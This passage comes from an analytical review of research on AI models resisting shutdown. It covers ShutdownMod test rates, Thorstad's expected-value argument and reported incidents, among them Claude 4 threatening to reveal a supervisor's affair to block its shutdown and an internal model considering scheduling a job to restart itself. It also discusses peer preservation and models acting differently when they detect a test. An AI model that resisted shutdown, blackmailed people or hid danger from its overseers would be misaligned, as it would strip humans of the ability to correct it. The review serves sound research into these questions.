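Without the check, a model that ignores false orders tends to ignore real ones too. Qwen stopped for none of the false orders but ignored almost half the real ones on Terminal-Bench, while Gemini obeyed nearly all the real ones and most of the false ones.

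The lower rates with the check seem to fit the off-switch game's prediction, since an order that anyone could have planted is weak evidence that the plan is bad. But the check came with instructions that identified the trusted operator and listed stopping as an available action. Those instructions alone could explain much of the difference, as they did in the maths tests. On Terminal-Bench, few of the models that called an order suspicious used the check.

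Some models carried on after the check had confirmed the order. This accounts for 60.8% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, or a little under 1% of all tests there. Some of these cases reflect confusion about the options. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses with a recorded reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply in at most 16% of tests in any of these conditions, far below the 40% in the other evaluation. The two evaluations differ in the task, the wording and what counts as resistance, so we can't treat either rate as a fixed property of the model.

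### What a shutdown request changes

None of these tasks involved a possible catastrophe, and Thorstad is mainly interested in cases that do. He argues that formal results such as Thornley's theorem about interfering with the shutdown button don't cover those cases, because they describe an agent that nobody has asked to shut down.

He compares the agent to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told. The dog would rather eat the thing than leave it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to obey. The theorem describes preferences like the first, but an emergency shutdown depends on whether the agent prefers to obey once it is told to stop.

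A shutdown order changes what the agent believes. Suppose continuing is worth 10 normally and −5,000 if it leads to a catastrophe, to which the agent assigns a probability of 0.1%. Continuing is then worth about 5, and shutting down is worth 0. Suppose also that people order a shutdown in 90% of the cases where a catastrophe is coming and in 1% of the others. After an order, the probability of catastrophe rises to about 8% and the value of continuing falls to about −404, so the agent prefers to shut down.

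A request also changes the agent's options, because blocking the button now means acting against someone's express wishes. An agent that cares about those wishes will no longer be indifferent to whether it has tried to manipulate the button, so it violates one of Thornley's six assumptions.

Defenders of the shutdown problem can reply that both changes help only if the agent already cares about the right things. If the agent in the example gives the catastrophe a value of 0 instead of −5,000, the order raises its probability estimate just as much, but continuing is still worth about 9.2. Thorstad anticipates this reply and says that anyone who makes it must state and support the assumption that advanced agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people express those preferences emphatically. This assumption is much stronger than the claim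 that agents won't always do what people want. Thorstad notes that his dog won't eat him even though it doesn't always do what he wants.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't supply this assumption, and without it they can't show that catastrophic resistance is likely. But an agent can also act before anyone makes a request, which is the situation the theorems describe. The agent that gives the catastrophe a value of 0 has a reason to keep people from noticing the danger, so that they never give the order, while an agent that counts the catastrophe in full has a reason to keep the warning available. Thorstad's own definition of the problem includes not preventing requests, so his argument must also cover this earlier stage, where it depends entirely on what the agent cares about.

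*ShutdownMod* provides no evidence about this stage because, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would score as fully compliant. There is at least one older example of a model trying to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad recounts a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

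Inc. Russia reports OpenAI's account of a case from actual use, in which an internal model working as a researcher's assistant read on Slack that an update might shut down its instance. The model considered scheduling an outside job to restart itself, but instead left handover notes and warned the researcher about the interruption. Marcus Williams of OpenAI does not regard this as misalignment yet, though he thinks such planning could make other incidents worse. Nobody outside the company has verified the account. A perfectly indifferent agent would have had no reason to write the notes, since it doesn't prepare for shutdown.

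### Self-preservation, unfinished work or unclear instructions

A model that keeps working after an order to stop might be protecting itself, trying to finish its task, or misreading its instructions. The sharp drop in resistance after a clear instruction counts against a strong drive to survive, but it does not rule out a weak one, because a model whose drive gives way to instructions would produce the same test results as a model with no such drive. Misreading is a poor explanation for Grok 4's behavior, since it still resisted in 67% of runs after the prompt explained that shutdown took priority over the task.

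Some of the *ShutdownMod* results suggest that models are trying to finish their work. A message that the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three collections. But that message didn't mention terminating the model, so a drive to survive would produce the same result. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recorded work to 1.2% near the end, and more models wrote that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, however, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it called the order suspicious less often.

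The models' explanations vary as much as their behaviour. Suspicion was the most common stated reason on Terminal-Bench, at 38.6% of non-compliant responses, and putting the task first was the most common on SWE-chat, at 25.8%. On SWE-bench, 52.1% gave no reason. One order to stop mentioned a nearly exhausted budget, and Kimi treated the order as a deadline: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort these explanations and caution that the explanations don't establish the underlying motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* likewise cautions that a model's answer of KEEP doesn't establish its motive.

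Self-preservation also can't explain why models sometimes protect other models. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study of this behaviour, which the researchers call peer preservation. They suggest that models may be imitating human concern for others, or may be generally averse to harming other agents.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes all these results harder to interpret. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, Fangcun found that the model it tested often appeared to do so. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each record came from a test. The average was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave records of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the better guide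 to ordinary behaviour, although a model under test may detect cues that the judges miss.

If models resist shutdown only to finish their work, the theory still applies, since the coffee robot had no separate goal of surviving either. The source of the goal matters for safety. When a user's prompt sets the task, another line in the prompt can usually give shutdown priority. A goal that a model acquired in training might be harder to override, and *ShutdownMod* tests only goals given in the prompt. Biyani and colleagues propose running it next on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals.
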